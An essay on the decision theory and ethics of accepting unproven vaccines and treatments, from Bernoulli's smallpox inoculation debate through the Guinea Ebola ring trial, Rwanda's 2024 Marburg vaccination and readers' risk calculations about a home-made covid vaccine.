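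D'Alembert had a better argument. He imagined a lottery in which half of the players die at once and the other half live for 100 years. The average is 50 years, more than most adults can expect, yet he thought nobody would want to play. In a public lecture, *Mathematics and Smallpox*, Körner replaces the lottery with a potion that either kills instantly or guarantees a number of happy years. If the chance of death is one half and the prize is 1,000 years, the average is 500 years. Many people would still refuse to drink it, and it is hard to call them irrational, so average lifespan cannot be all that matters.

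But someone can refuse the potion and still accept inoculation. The potion makes death within the next few decades much more likely, whereas inoculation with a one-in-200 risk makes it less likely over any period longer than a few months. By Bernoulli's figures, 1,012 of 1,300 inoculated newborns would be alive at the age of one, compared with 1,000 of 1,300 who weren't inoculated, and the inoculated group would stay ahead at every later age. The potion is more like an inoculation that kills 10.6% of babies, which would leave fewer of the inoculated alive at each age until about 15 and more afterwards. People could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that inoculation, depending on how they value the early years against the later ones.

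### The state and the individual

Bernoulli argued that the state would benefit even if inoculation killed 10.6% of newborns. Those who died would be small children, whom he called "useless to the State", while the number reaching 25 would rise from 565 to 576. He asked readers to compare 1,000 children who all die at 20 with 1,000 of whom half die in infancy and the rest at 40. Both groups live 20,000 years in total, but the first group would soon die out.

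D'Alembert considered nearly the same two cases from the point of view of someone who has to live through one of them. In the first case, that person is guaranteed a certain span of life, and in the second they have an even chance of dying now or living twice as long. The two men could both be right, since a state needs a supply of adults, and that supply doesn't depend on which children grow up.

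Bernoulli recognised that the state's interest in inoculation and the individual's were separate questions. His *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* (1760) names humanity and the interest of the state as the two great motives for inoculation, and adds that humanity would remain a motive even if smallpox attacked only the old. In his memoir he concluded that both rulers and fathers should favour inoculation, but allowed that adults who had not had smallpox might need a separate calculation. D'Alembert thought that the interests of the state and the individual could be very different. Tröhler's *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* (2020) treats the dispute as an early example of a problem medicine still faces in deciding how far results from groups apply to one patient.

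At a realistic risk of one in 200, the state and the individual had little to disagree about. They were more likely to disagree about contagion, because inoculated people could infect others with ordinary smallpox. Körner argues that inoculating half of London would have been worse than inoculating nobody. A rich family could isolate an inoculated child, and had much less reason than a government to worry about the neighbours.

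### When the only outcomes are living and dying

Suppose someone cares only about whether they are alive at the end of some period, and knows their total chance of death under each option, from the disease and the vaccine or treatment combined. Decision theorists say that the option with the lower chance of death dominates the other, because it makes the better of the two outcomes more likely. Any rule that respects dominance will favour that option, however cautious the rule is.

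How cautious a person is doesn't change which option is better for them, because both options carry the same worst outcome. The nurse in the high-risk example has a 12% chance of dying if they refuse the product and about a 9.1% chance if they accept it, so being terrified of dying gives them even more reason to accept. The healthy adult in the low-risk example has a risk of 100 per million if they refuse and 176 per million if they accept, so they have no reason to accept even if they enjoy taking risks.

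The risks of a vaccine or treatment and the risk of the disease have to be compared over a period long enough to include both. Harms from the product often appear within weeks, but a person may not catch the disease for months, so almost any vaccine looks worse than going without it if the comparison covers only three days.

People may have reasons to refuse a product that lowers their total risk of death. They may doubt the figures, or think that being killed by a vaccine is worse than being killed by a virus. They may also care about outcomes between full health and death, in which case their attitude to risk can change which choice is better for them.

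### When there are outcomes in between

Consider a disease that makes people very ill but does not kill them, and a product that occasionally does. A person counts the illness as a loss of 10 and death as a loss of 1,000. If they refuse, they have a 20% chance of the illness. If they accept, that falls to 5%, but they have a 0.14% chance of being killed by the product. The expected losses are:

Refusing: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0

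Accepting: 0.0014 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.9

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, accepting is the rational choice. The theory accounts for risk aversion only through the values assigned to the outcomes. Someone who counts death as a loss of 1,100 would refuse, because accepting would have an expected loss of 2.04.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this leaves something out. A person gets only one of the possible outcomes, not the average of them, and so may reasonably care about how bad the worst ones are as well as about the average. Her rule starts from the worst outcome. It then adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, which makes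 the person cautious. The values become:

Refusing: −10 + 0.80² × 10 = −3.60

Accepting: −1,000 + 0.9986² × 990 + 0.9486² × 10 = −3.77

Refusing is now slightly better. The table also shows what happens if the product kills 0.10% of recipients instead of 0.14%.

| Measure | Refuse | Accept, 0.14% risk of death | Accept, 0.10% risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Value with r(p) = p² | −3.60 | −3.77 | −2.97 |

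At a 0.10% risk of death, both rules favour accepting. They disagree only when that risk is between about 0.131% and 0.150%, so this degree of risk aversion changes the decision only near the break-even value. The range is narrow because squaring nearly doubles the weight of a rare death but also raises the weight of the 20% chance of illness from refusing, from 0.20 to 0.36.

Only extreme caution changes the answer much. With r(p) = p¹⁰, the highest acceptable risk of death falls to about 0.05%, a third of the ordinary figure. But a person that cautious, if they valued every dollar equally, would trade a 50% chance of winning $1,000 for about one dollar.

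In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), D'Alembert asks why an expectation should be proportional to the probability itself rather than to "a power or even a function of this probability". He would have preferred an even chance of 1,000 écus to a one-in-2,000 chance of a million, although the averages are equal. In the same letters he makes a famous mistake about coin tosses, treating three unequally likely results as equally likely, so his contemporaries had some reason to ignore his doubts.

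The main objection to Buchak's rule is that it can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose the disease has only a 50% chance of reaching a person's town, and they would take the product, if at all, only after it arrived. This halves the probability of every loss, and the values are −1.90 for refusing and −1.89 for accepting, so they plan to accept. If the disease arrives, the values return to −3.60 and −3.77, and they refuse, although they have learned nothing new about the product. One reply is that they should make a plan and keep to it, but then their choice depends on when they began planning.

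Someone who has already raised the loss from death to 1,100 because the gamble frightens them should not also apply a cautious r, because that would count the same worry twice.

### Regret

Some decision theories take into account regret, the pain of comparing what happened with what would have happened under the other choice. If the only outcomes are survival and death, and a death caused by accepting the vaccine or treatment is as regrettable as one caused by refusing it, the best way to avoid regret is still to choose the lower total risk. This argument applies mainly to parents and doctors who choose for someone else, because people who die from their own choice don't live to regret it.

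People may regret accepting a vaccine or treatment that harms them more than refusing one that would have helped. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, asked 62 students about two investors who had made the same profit, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the other choice would have earned each investor more, 42 students thought the one who kept their shares would feel better. When it would have earned less, 36 thought the one who switched would feel better and 24 thought the opposite, a difference that could be due to chance. If people do take extra pleasure in actions that turn out well, someone who considers only the regret they might feel after accepting will judge refusing too favorably.

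People who refuse are also less likely to find out if they were wrong. Someone who collapses an hour after an injection will probably blame the injection, but someone who refuses a product with a 30% chance of working and then falls ill will never know whether it would have helped. Refusing may therefore lead to less regret even when it leads to more illness. People can reasonably count that peace of mind as a benefit, though it doesn't improve their health.

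### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far the person has known the odds, but the odds for an unproven product are often unknown, which is called ambiguity. Someone who maximises expected utility still makes a best estimate, using averages even for an uncertain harm. Other rules consider a range of possibilities. The economist Charles Manski has applied several of these rules to decisions about medical treatment and vaccination.

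Suppose a person's background risk is 5,000 deaths per million. The evidence shows only that a product prevents between 0 and 80% of those deaths and kills between 0 and 1,000 of every million people who take it. The table gives the total deaths per million for each of the four combinations of these extremes.

| Case | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Works well, harmless | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Works well, harmful | 5,000 | 2,000 |
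| Useless, harmless | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Useless, harmful | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that means refusing, because the worst case is 5,000 deaths if the product is refused and 6,000 if it is accepted. Following the rule would mean refusing almost every unproven product, because almost any of them could turn out to be useless and slightly harmful. Someone who followed it would turn down a product with a 99% chance of saving their life if there were a 1% chance that it would make things slightly worse.

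The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. Accepting could lead to at most 1,000 more deaths per million than refusing, while refusing could lead to at most 4,000 more than accepting, so the rule favours accepting. Its weakness is that it ignores how likely each mistake is. Suppose a herbal remedy would prevent about 1% of the deaths on average and kill 500 people per million. Accepting it would lead to 450 more deaths per million on average than refusing it, but minimax regret would still favour accepting as long as nobody can exclude the possibility that the remedy works very well.

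A more moderate rule is to calculate the expected result using the least favourable figures the evidence allows. If the evidence shows that a product prevents at least 5% of deaths on average and kills at most 100 people per million, it saves a net 150 lives per million even on these figures, and a very cautious person can accept it. Someone who dislikes ambiguity therefore needs the lowest credible benefit and the highest credible harm more than the best estimates. They also have to be as cautious about refusing the product as about accepting it. With a new virus, the danger of the disease may be less certain than the danger of a vaccine that millions of people have already taken for something else.

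People seem to dislike missing information even when it makes no difference to the odds. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (2012) describe experiments in which people were more reluctant to vaccinate an imaginary child when the deaths the vaccine caused were all in a particular risk group. The overall chance of death was the same, and no available test could show whether the child was in that group. Ixchiq may be a real example of such a vaccine, if its worst effects fall mainly on people with certain antibodies.

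### A fixed limit on risk

Another approach is to refuse any product whose risk of death is above a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000. Nobody then has to estimate the benefit, so nobody can exaggerate it. But a fixed limit doesn't account for the danger of the disease. If the product in the high-risk example killed one nurse in 1,000, its risk would be ten times the limit, but it would still save a net 27,800 lives per million.

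Another problem with setting a limit on the risk of each treatment is that the total risk someone may run depends on how many separate decisions it is divided into. Bernoulli imagined that fourteen equally deadly diseases cause all deaths before old age, and that there is an inoculation against each one, which kills one in 100 of those who receive it. A person who receives all fourteen has a 13% chance of being killed by an inoculation and otherwise lives to old age. A person who receives none faces the death rates of the 1760s, when a quarter or more of all children died in their first year. A limit of one in 200 on the risk of death from each inoculation would rule out all fourteen, while a limit of one in 100 would permit all of them, with a combined risk of 13%.

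It makes more sense to require a margin, for example by accepting a product only if its estimated benefit is at least three times its estimated harm. This still takes the danger of the disease into account and allows for over-optimistic estimates. The drawback is that if the estimates are accurate, people whose benefit is twice the harm will refuse something that would have helped them.

### Causing harm and allowing it

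Many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Baron and Ritov describe an experiment they published in 1990, in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants gave the highest death rate they would tolerate from it. If only the child's survival mattered, any rate below 10 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Most people answered well below 9 in 10,000. Their answers averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

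Psychologists call this omission bias, and some evidence suggests that it affects real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist vaccination. The readers of one magazine are a narrow sample, though, and parents who already distrusted the vaccine may have answered the hypothetical questions to match that distrust.

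The tendency to judge harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions has held up in later research. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Jamison and colleagues repeated a 1991 experiment with 313 people in 2020 and found the same tendency. Their study did not test decisions about vaccination. Many people also do not show the tendency. In one of the 1991 scenarios, a tennis player either recommends a dish that will make an opponent ill or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Ten of 33 people thought the recommendation was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference.

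The effect can depend on whom the choice is for. Scientific American reported an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu outbreak with a 10% chance of death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of death. People choosing as a parent, a doctor or a medical director accepted the vaccine more often than people choosing for themselves. D'Alembert would have expected parents to be the most reluctant. Ritov and Baron's flu experiment had found no significant difference between decisions for one person and for a group, so it is unclear how much the role matters.

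Reluctance in these experiments may not always be a bias. *Flu Math*, a reply also published in Scientific American, points out that authorities tend to favour action, so people may not believe the figures they are given. A participant who suspected that the true risk from flu was half the stated 10 in 10,000 would tolerate a vaccine risk of up to 5 in 10,000, which is the average answer the reluctant participants gave. Someone offered a real unproven product has even more reason to doubt the figures. They should allow for that doubt in their estimates of the benefit and the harm, and not add a separate penalty for harm caused by acting, because that would count the same doubt twice.

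Philosophers such as Philippa Foot have also given a moral argument for the distinction. They hold that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. A vaccine that kills a few children may be similar, since some of them would have survived the epidemic and the benefit goes to other children. Participants in the flu experiment seem to have reasoned in a similar way, because their reluctance fell sharply when they learned that the children killed by the vaccine were the same ones who would have died of flu.

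The reply is that the surgeon's victim gains nothing from the operation, whereas every vaccinated child starts with a lower chance of dying. Nobody knows in advance which children the vaccine will kill, so a parent can accept it for the child's own sake. This reply is weaker when an authority vaccinates people at low risk from the disease to protect others, because the vaccine's risk to some of them may outweigh its benefit to them. The moral argument has almost no force for adults deciding only for themselves, because the person who may be harmed is also the one who may benefit, and has agreed to the risk.

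People who decide for others still feel responsible for the outcome. D'Alembert said that he could not blame a father who was afraid to have his son inoculated, because if the boy died from the inoculation, the father would reproach himself forever. But Benjamin Franklin, who lost a four-year-old son to smallpox in 1736, wrote in his autobiography that he still bitterly regretted not having had the boy inoculated. A parent's anguish matters, but a parent who avoids it by choosing the more dangerous option puts the child at greater risk.

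Someone who still thinks that harm from acting is worse can account for this by multiplying H in the acceptance rule. The reluctant participants in the flu experiment, who tolerated half the risk of the disease, in effect doubled H. Doubling it would change the decision only for products whose benefit is less than twice their harm. For the nurse, refusing would make sense only if a death caused by the product counted as 288 times as bad as a death from the disease. The figure is about 15 for the father of a newborn in Bernoulli's model, whose child has a 7.7% chance of dying from smallpox and a 0.5% chance of dying from inoculation.

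## Taking it now, waiting for evidence, or joining a trial

Someone offered an unproven product usually doesn't have to accept or refuse it on the spot, as the nurse and the healthy adult did. They can wait until researchers know more about it, and can sometimes join a trial. Waiting is attractive because a person who refuses today can accept next month, but nobody can take back an injection. (A patient taking tablets can at least stop at the first bad sign.) However, a person can catch the disease while waiting, and that can't be undone either.

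### What waiting is worth

The value of information is how much a person can expect a decision to improve if they get evidence before making it. Evidence has this value only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the product in the two invented examples has a defect that kills 2% of recipients. Without the defect, it is harmless. These assumptions replace the earlier risk of one death in 10,000. A trial will show halfway through the window whether the defect exists, and half of the infection risk falls before that point and half after.

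For the nurse, the product prevents 28,800 deaths per million on average. The defect would kill 20,000 per million, and a 10% chance of that counts as 2,000. The number of lives saved per million is therefore:

Taking it now: 28,800 − 0.1 × 20,000 = 26,800

A nurse who waits has no protection during the first half of the window, so the product can then prevent only 14,400 deaths. The nurse takes the product if the trial finds no defect, but refuses it if the trial finds one, because the product would then cause 20,000 deaths while preventing 14,400.

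Waiting: 0.9 × 14,400 + 0.1 × 0 = 12,960

The same steps for the healthy adult, for whom the product prevents 24 deaths per million over the whole window and 12 over the second half, give:

Taking it now: 24 − 0.1 × 20,000 = −1,976

Waiting: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8, or about 11

The nurse should take the product now, and the healthy adult should wait. But the adult gains so little by waiting that a few hours spent getting the injection might cancel the gain.

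At the start of the window, even an immediate trial result would not change the nurse's decision, because a product with the defect would still save a net 8,800 lives per million. Halfway through, the result could change the decision, but waiting until then would already have lost 14,400 lives per million. In return, the nurse would get a 10% chance of avoiding a net loss of 5,600 lives per million, an expected saving of only 560.

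Waiting would be better for the nurse if the possible defect killed more than about 16% of recipients instead of 2%. It would also be slightly better if the nurse could work away from patients until the trial results came out. The nurse would then face no infection risk in the first half, so taking the product at once would save 12,400 lives per million, compared with 12,960 for waiting.

These figures assume that the trial reports on time. A small trial can settle whether the product kills 2% of recipients, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance that 150 recipients all survived. Efficacy takes longer to establish, and the epidemic may end first. *Investigational Vaccine Implementation in Emerging Outbreaks* (Bosché, 2025) cites a report in *Science* that only one of 13 vaccine and treatment trials during the West African Ebola epidemic reached a conclusive result. If the result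 never comes, a nurse who waited for it may lose most of the benefit of accepting, while a healthy adult loses nothing because refusing was already the better choice.

### What joining a trial changes

Trial staff screen participants for conditions that would make the product dangerous, watch them for reactions and treat any that occur. This makes taking the product somewhat safer in a trial than outside one. But participants may get a placebo, or get the product weeks later than they would like. *Ethics of emerging infectious disease outbreak responses* points out that trials also often take a long time to set up and exclude some of the people who want to join.

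Suppose a trial gives half of its participants the product immediately and the other half a placebo, then offers the product to the placebo group if the trial finds no defect. A participant's expected result is the average of the expected results of taking the product now and of waiting. The table shows the lives saved per million people, compared with never taking the product.

| Choice | Low-risk example | High-risk example |
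|---|---|---|
| Take it now | −1,976 | 26,800 |
| Wait for the result | 11 | 12,960 |
| Join the trial | −983 | 19,880 |

The nurse's best option is to take the product outside the trial, or to join the trial if that is the only way to get it early. For the healthy adult, joining adds about a one in 1,000 risk of death, so joining makes sense only as a way of helping others.

Joining a trial can greatly help others. If 150 healthy adults receive the product in the trial, the defect will kill 0.3 of them on average. The result will save about 11 lives per million healthy adults who waited for it, so the trial prevents more deaths than it causes if more than about 28,000 people are waiting. If the 150 recipients are nurses instead, the product saves about four of their lives. This is a good reason to test a product first among people in serious danger from the disease. Researchers also learn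 sooner whether the product works, because more of those people will encounter the infection.

### The Guinea ring vaccination trial

Researchers in Guinea applied this idea in 2015, when they tested the vaccine that later became Ervebo. The West African epidemic was fading, and only about 0.13% of people in the three worst-affected countries had caught Ebola, so an ordinary trial would have needed an enormous number of volunteers. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team looked for people at higher risk. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a new case, they listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, typically about 80 people, and called this group a ring. Across all the rings, 0.9% of people developed Ebola, about seven times the rate in the general population.

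The team closed each list before randomly assigning the ring to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later. According to *The ring vaccination trial*, a placebo was unacceptable in Guinea because it would have left vulnerable people unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available.

The researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after randomisation, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them. In those first days, 20 eligible people in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed rings developed Ebola, which suggests the two groups faced similar risks. From day 10, there were no cases among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately and 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings.

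That comparison is not quite fair, because the first group includes only people who agreed to vaccination. *Use of Ebola Vaccine*, a set of American recommendations, reports the earlier analysis of people who took part, in which none of 2,108 in the immediate rings fell ill, compared with 10 of 1,429 in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 63.5%.

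On 31 July the trial's safety board recommended ending randomisation, although the result had narrowly missed the statistical threshold chosen in advance. The board saw little prospect of finding many more rings. From then on, the team offered every new ring immediate vaccination, and soon included children aged six and over. By the end, 5,837 people had received the vaccine. Doctors attributed two serious reactions to it, and possibly a third, and all three people recovered. With no deaths attributed to the vaccine, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about one in 1,900 for its death rate.

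Most of the ten participants who fell ill in the delayed rings would probably have escaped Ebola if the team had vaccinated them at once. Bosché repeats an objection that delay is ethically similar to a placebo, because people go without the vaccine just when their risk is highest. The trial's results support this objection, since nobody in any ring fell ill more than 32 days after randomisation. By the time the vaccine could protect the delayed group, most of the danger had passed. *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* replies that withholding a licensed vaccine would be unethical, but that no proven Ebola vaccine existed in 2015. This is a good defence of the researchers, but it would not have given a contact any reason to prefer the delayed group.

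### Emergency use outside trials

WHO has a framework for situations where nobody can start a trial in time. It is called "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", or MEURI, and grew out of an expert panel that WHO convened during the West African Ebola epidemic. *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies* and WHO's *Off-label use of medicines for COVID-19* list its conditions.

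An unproven treatment may be used outside a trial only if no proven treatment exists and a trial cannot start immediately. Early evidence must support its safety and efficacy, and a qualified scientific committee must have proposed using it this way. A research ethics committee and the national health authorities must approve the plan, and there must be enough resources to limit the risks. Each patient, or a legal representative, must give informed consent. Doctors must then monitor the patients, record what happens and share the results promptly.

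Requiring evidence of efficacy improves on compassionate use, an older practice in which doctors give an unproven drug to individual patients. *Ethics of emerging infectious disease outbreak responses* describes the test for compassionate use as whether the drug's probable risk is no greater than the disease's. This test leaves out the chance that the drug works. The Ebola drug considered earlier has a 10% chance of working and would save only 1.5% of patients on average. It would pass the test even if it killed 5%, because the disease kills about half.

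The condition about trials preserves the chance to learn which treatments work best. Without the PALM trial, doctors in the Congo might never have learned that two of the four Ebola drugs they were using were much better than the others.

Critics doubt that the framework works well in practice. Reis (2024), who works on health ethics at WHO, describes a surge of "unjustified, unconstrained use" of unproven products during the covid pandemic. Epidemic Ethics' *Using unproven clinical interventions* (2022) reports that the framework is little known and inherently complex, which makes it hard for ethics committees to apply. Formal use was rare at first. According to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*, only two of the 24 new Ebola protocols that WHO's ethics committee reviewed between August 2014 and April 2016 were for monitored emergency use.

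Others object to the category itself. WHO designed MEURI as a middle ground between ordinary care and research, but Schaefer (2024) argues that it is really research. If so, it should meet the same standards as other research. In *Revisiting the Term “Compassionate Use” and Leadership of the World Health Organization*, Teraoka, Ono and colleagues (2022) criticise WHO for replacing a familiar term with a new one. They accept that patients sometimes need unproven drugs, but want such use to remain exceptional because its rules are much more lenient than those for trials.

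Schaefer's objection matters most for the evidence. Monitoring patients without a control group rarely shows whether a product works, and calling it a contribution to knowledge may make it easier for an authority to delay a trial that would give a clear answer.

### Rwanda's choice in 2024

Rwanda faced this choice when Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola with no licensed vaccine or treatment, began spreading there in September 2024, mostly among health workers. The Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit, had a vaccine in phase 2 trials. Rwanda first announced a randomised trial, but two days later decided to vaccinate as many frontline workers as possible without a control group. The institute's *Q&A* says that vaccination began ten days after the government declared the outbreak, and that about 1,700 people received the vaccine.

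For a health worker treating Marburg patients, the case for accepting the vaccine was strong. In earlier outbreaks, 24% to 88% of patients had died. None of the 56 participants in the phase 1 trials had a serious adverse event, and more than 5,000 people had received other vaccines built on the same base. These workers were in much the same position as the nurse, who does better taking the product now than joining a trial.

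Bosché defends the government's decision on similar grounds, adding that skipping randomisation let the government prioritise health workers and that local people had concerns about a trial. In a survey of people involved in African health research, fewer than a quarter thought placebo-controlled trials ethical during very deadly outbreaks. Local opposition is a serious obstacle. Prioritising health workers is a weaker reason to skip randomisation, because researchers could have enrolled only health workers and randomised among them. Marburg's deadliness increases the possible benefit of a vaccine, but not the chance that the vaccine works.

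Galvin (2024) reports in *How a small vaccine developer got Marburg jabs to Rwanda outbreak* that researchers would therefore not find out whether the vaccine protects people, only how safe it is and whether it produces an immune response. *Targeted Medical Interventions for the Prevention and Treatment of Viral Hemorrhagic Fever* records 1,710 recipients and no serious adverse events related to the vaccine, which by the rule of three excludes rates of such events above one in 570. The phase 1 trials alone could exclude only rates above one in 19.

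The low death rate in the outbreak (15 of 66 patients, or 23%) does not show that the vaccine worked, because Rwanda also had good critical care and treated most patients with the antiviral remdesivir. Three of the 52 patients who received remdesivir died, compared with 12 of the 14 who did not receive it. That difference is also hard to interpret, because the figures do not account for how ill the patients were.

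A randomised trial would probably not have settled the question either. Vaccination began in early October, so a trial that counted cases from day 10, as in Guinea, could have used only those from about the middle of the month. By 24 October Rwanda had recorded 64 of its 66 cases. The government did later plan a randomised stage for about 1,000 people, including mine workers, half of whom would have waited 21 days, but the outbreak was subsiding before that stage could begin. So a control group would probably have added little knowledge, though nobody could have known that when the government decided to go without one. If the outbreak had lasted for months, the lack of a control group could have left doctors in later outbreaks without an answer they badly needed.

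Other countries have since used randomisation in outbreak vaccine trials. The Sabin Vaccine Institute's *2025 Spotlight* says that Ethiopia's trial of the same vaccine, during the country's first Marburg outbreak, included a randomised group. Uganda began a ring vaccination trial against Sudan virus, another cause of Ebola disease, within days of confirming an outbreak in 2025, according to *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty*. The dispute over how to use vaccines in an outbreak resumed in 2026 with the Tumaini trial.

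### Should deadlier diseases have a lower standard of proof?

Rwanda's medicines regulator approved the import of the vaccine three days after the government declared the outbreak. *Aligning Licensure and Recommended Use to Expedite Vaccine Access* cites this as an example for other regulators. It argues that regulators should accept a different standard of evidence in emergencies, while separate expert committees advise on who should take the product.

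Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* how much the standard of evidence for approving a drug should vary between diseases. Regulators normally want a trial result strong enough that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of producing it. With a stricter threshold, they approve fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones. Isakov and colleagues argue that the threshold should be looser for a deadly disease with no treatment, because rejecting a good drug is then a worse mistake than approving a useless one.

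An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. For a disease with N patients and a trial with n people in each group, the expected harm is:

p₀ × c₁ × (N × α + n) + p₁ × c₂ × N × (β + γ × n)

Here p₀ is the chance that the drug is useless and p₁ the chance that it works. The term c₁ is the harm to a patient who takes a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ is the harm to one who goes without a good drug. The threshold, α, is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. The last term covers the delay that each extra participant causes, with γ set at 0.00004. The best trial has the threshold and size that minimize the total.

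They assumed a 50% chance that the drug works and set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, on a scale where death is 1. They estimated c₂ for each disease from American figures on death and disability. The table shows some of the results.

| Disease | Severity, c₂ | Best threshold | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Pneumococcal pneumonia | 0.30 | 9.5% | 1,550 |
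| Influenza | 0.20 | 6.0% | 1,744 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 paper gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If its assumptions are right, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too loose for prostate cancer.

A 50% chance of working is a reasonable assumption for a company's infectious disease drug entering phase 3, since about half of these drugs win approval, but it is too high for many drugs that doctors try in an epidemic. If the chance is 20%, the same formula lowers the best threshold for pancreatic cancer from 28% to about 7%. If a regulator kept the 28% threshold when only 20% of the drugs it tested worked, more than half of the drugs it approved would not work.

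Some statisticians object to using such a starting probability at all because they consider it subjective. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) argues that it is better understood as information from before the study, and that researchers already use such information to choose a trial's size. That is a fair answer where good base rates exist, but for a new kind of product against a new virus, experts' estimates of the probability can easily differ by a factor of two or more, and the threshold changes with those estimates.

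The single figure for side effects causes a similar problem. If a drug were four times as harmful as the paper assumes, the threshold for pancreatic cancer would also fall to about 7%. People often know how severe a disease is before anyone has good evidence about a new drug's harms, so a regulator could loosen the standard for a product that needs a stricter one.

The proposal also fits treatments better than vaccines. For a vaccine, a regulator would have to reduce c₂ to reflect the risk of infection. A loose standard could make sense for a drug for Ebola patients, or a vaccine for the nurses who treat them, even if it doesn't for a vaccine offered to a whole country.

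Approval can also make a mistake harder to correct. The Guinea researchers could delay vaccination in half the rings because no licensed vaccine existed. If a regulator had already approved the vaccine on weak evidence, that delay would have been much harder to justify, even though nobody would have known whether the vaccine worked.

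## Worked case: a home-made covid vaccine in early 2021

In February 2021 many healthy adults were still waiting for a proven covid vaccine, which they expected to get within months. A few took an unproven one in the meantime. Readers of the online forum LessWrong tried to calculate whether to do the same, and disagreed mostly about how likely it was to work and what harm it might do.

### The vaccine and the people who took it

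The Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC) is a group of scientists with ties to Harvard and MIT. *Self-experimentation, ethics, and regulation of vaccines* (Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues, 2020) describes its product as a nasal vaccine made of synthetic copies of short pieces of the virus's proteins. The group published the design in July 2020 and revised it often. *US scientists taking home-made Covid vaccines* (Times Higher Education, 2020) reports that by December the group's lead organiser, Preston Estep, had taken nine versions. He knew of about 100 other users and said the vaccine had made none of them ill.

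Two users had later caught covid, and Estep said that their doses might have got too warm. Even without that excuse, two infections would be weak evidence of whether the vaccine worked. If 5% of such people would normally have been infected over the period, a hundred users of a useless vaccine would still have two or fewer infections in total about 12% of the time.

John Wentworth posted on LessWrong about his own batch on 3 February 2021. He and his girlfriend had taken a dose the day before. The materials cost about $1,000. He expected to be offered a proven vaccine in about four months. He had looked for test results from earlier users and found none.

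### The readers' calculations

One reader of johnswentworth's post, who used the name DirectedEvolution, estimated what the vaccine was worth to them in money:

0.334 × 0.05 × 0.004 × $10,000,000 = $668

The first figure is the approval rate for company vaccines entering phase 1, from Wong and colleagues. The second is the reader's chance of catching covid before getting a proven vaccine. The third is a 0.2% chance of dying if infected, doubled to allow for suffering and lasting disability. The last is the value the reader placed on their own life. Since $668 is less than $1,000, the reader concluded that the project was worthwhile only if at least one other person also took the vaccine.

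This is the left side of the acceptance rule, with efficacy set at 100%. The right side includes the price but omits H, the expected harm, and another reader objected that the vaccine might cause an autoimmune disease or make covid worse. Omitting H matters because the benefit is so small. Counting disability as the first reader did, the vaccine prevents the equivalent of about 67 deaths per million people. At $10 million per life, the price is equivalent to 100 deaths per million, or 50 each if two people split it. In that case, the vaccine is worth taking only if it kills fewer than 17 people per million, or about one in 60,000.

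A third reader calculated that the vaccine would give someone with 50 years left to live about 1.2 days of extra life. The reader could gain that much time for less money by taking half a week of unpaid leave.

A reader called kuudes did include harm, and measured everything in lasting injuries instead of deaths. With a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting harm from the vaccine and a 1% chance of lasting harm from covid, taking the vaccine made sense if:

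chance of protection × infection risk > 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%

A friend of this reader estimated the chance of protection at about 40%, based on RaDVaC's design document. At that estimate, the vaccine was worth taking if the risk of infection was above 2.5%. For someone over 80 with a 25% chance of dying if infected, the threshold was only 0.1%.

Both inputs about the vaccine came from reading a document written by its designers. The reader cited the narcolepsy caused by Pandemrix to support the harm figure, but professionals had manufactured and tested that vaccine. If the home-made vaccine caused lasting harm to one user in 1,000, a young adult would need an infection risk above 25% to justify taking it.

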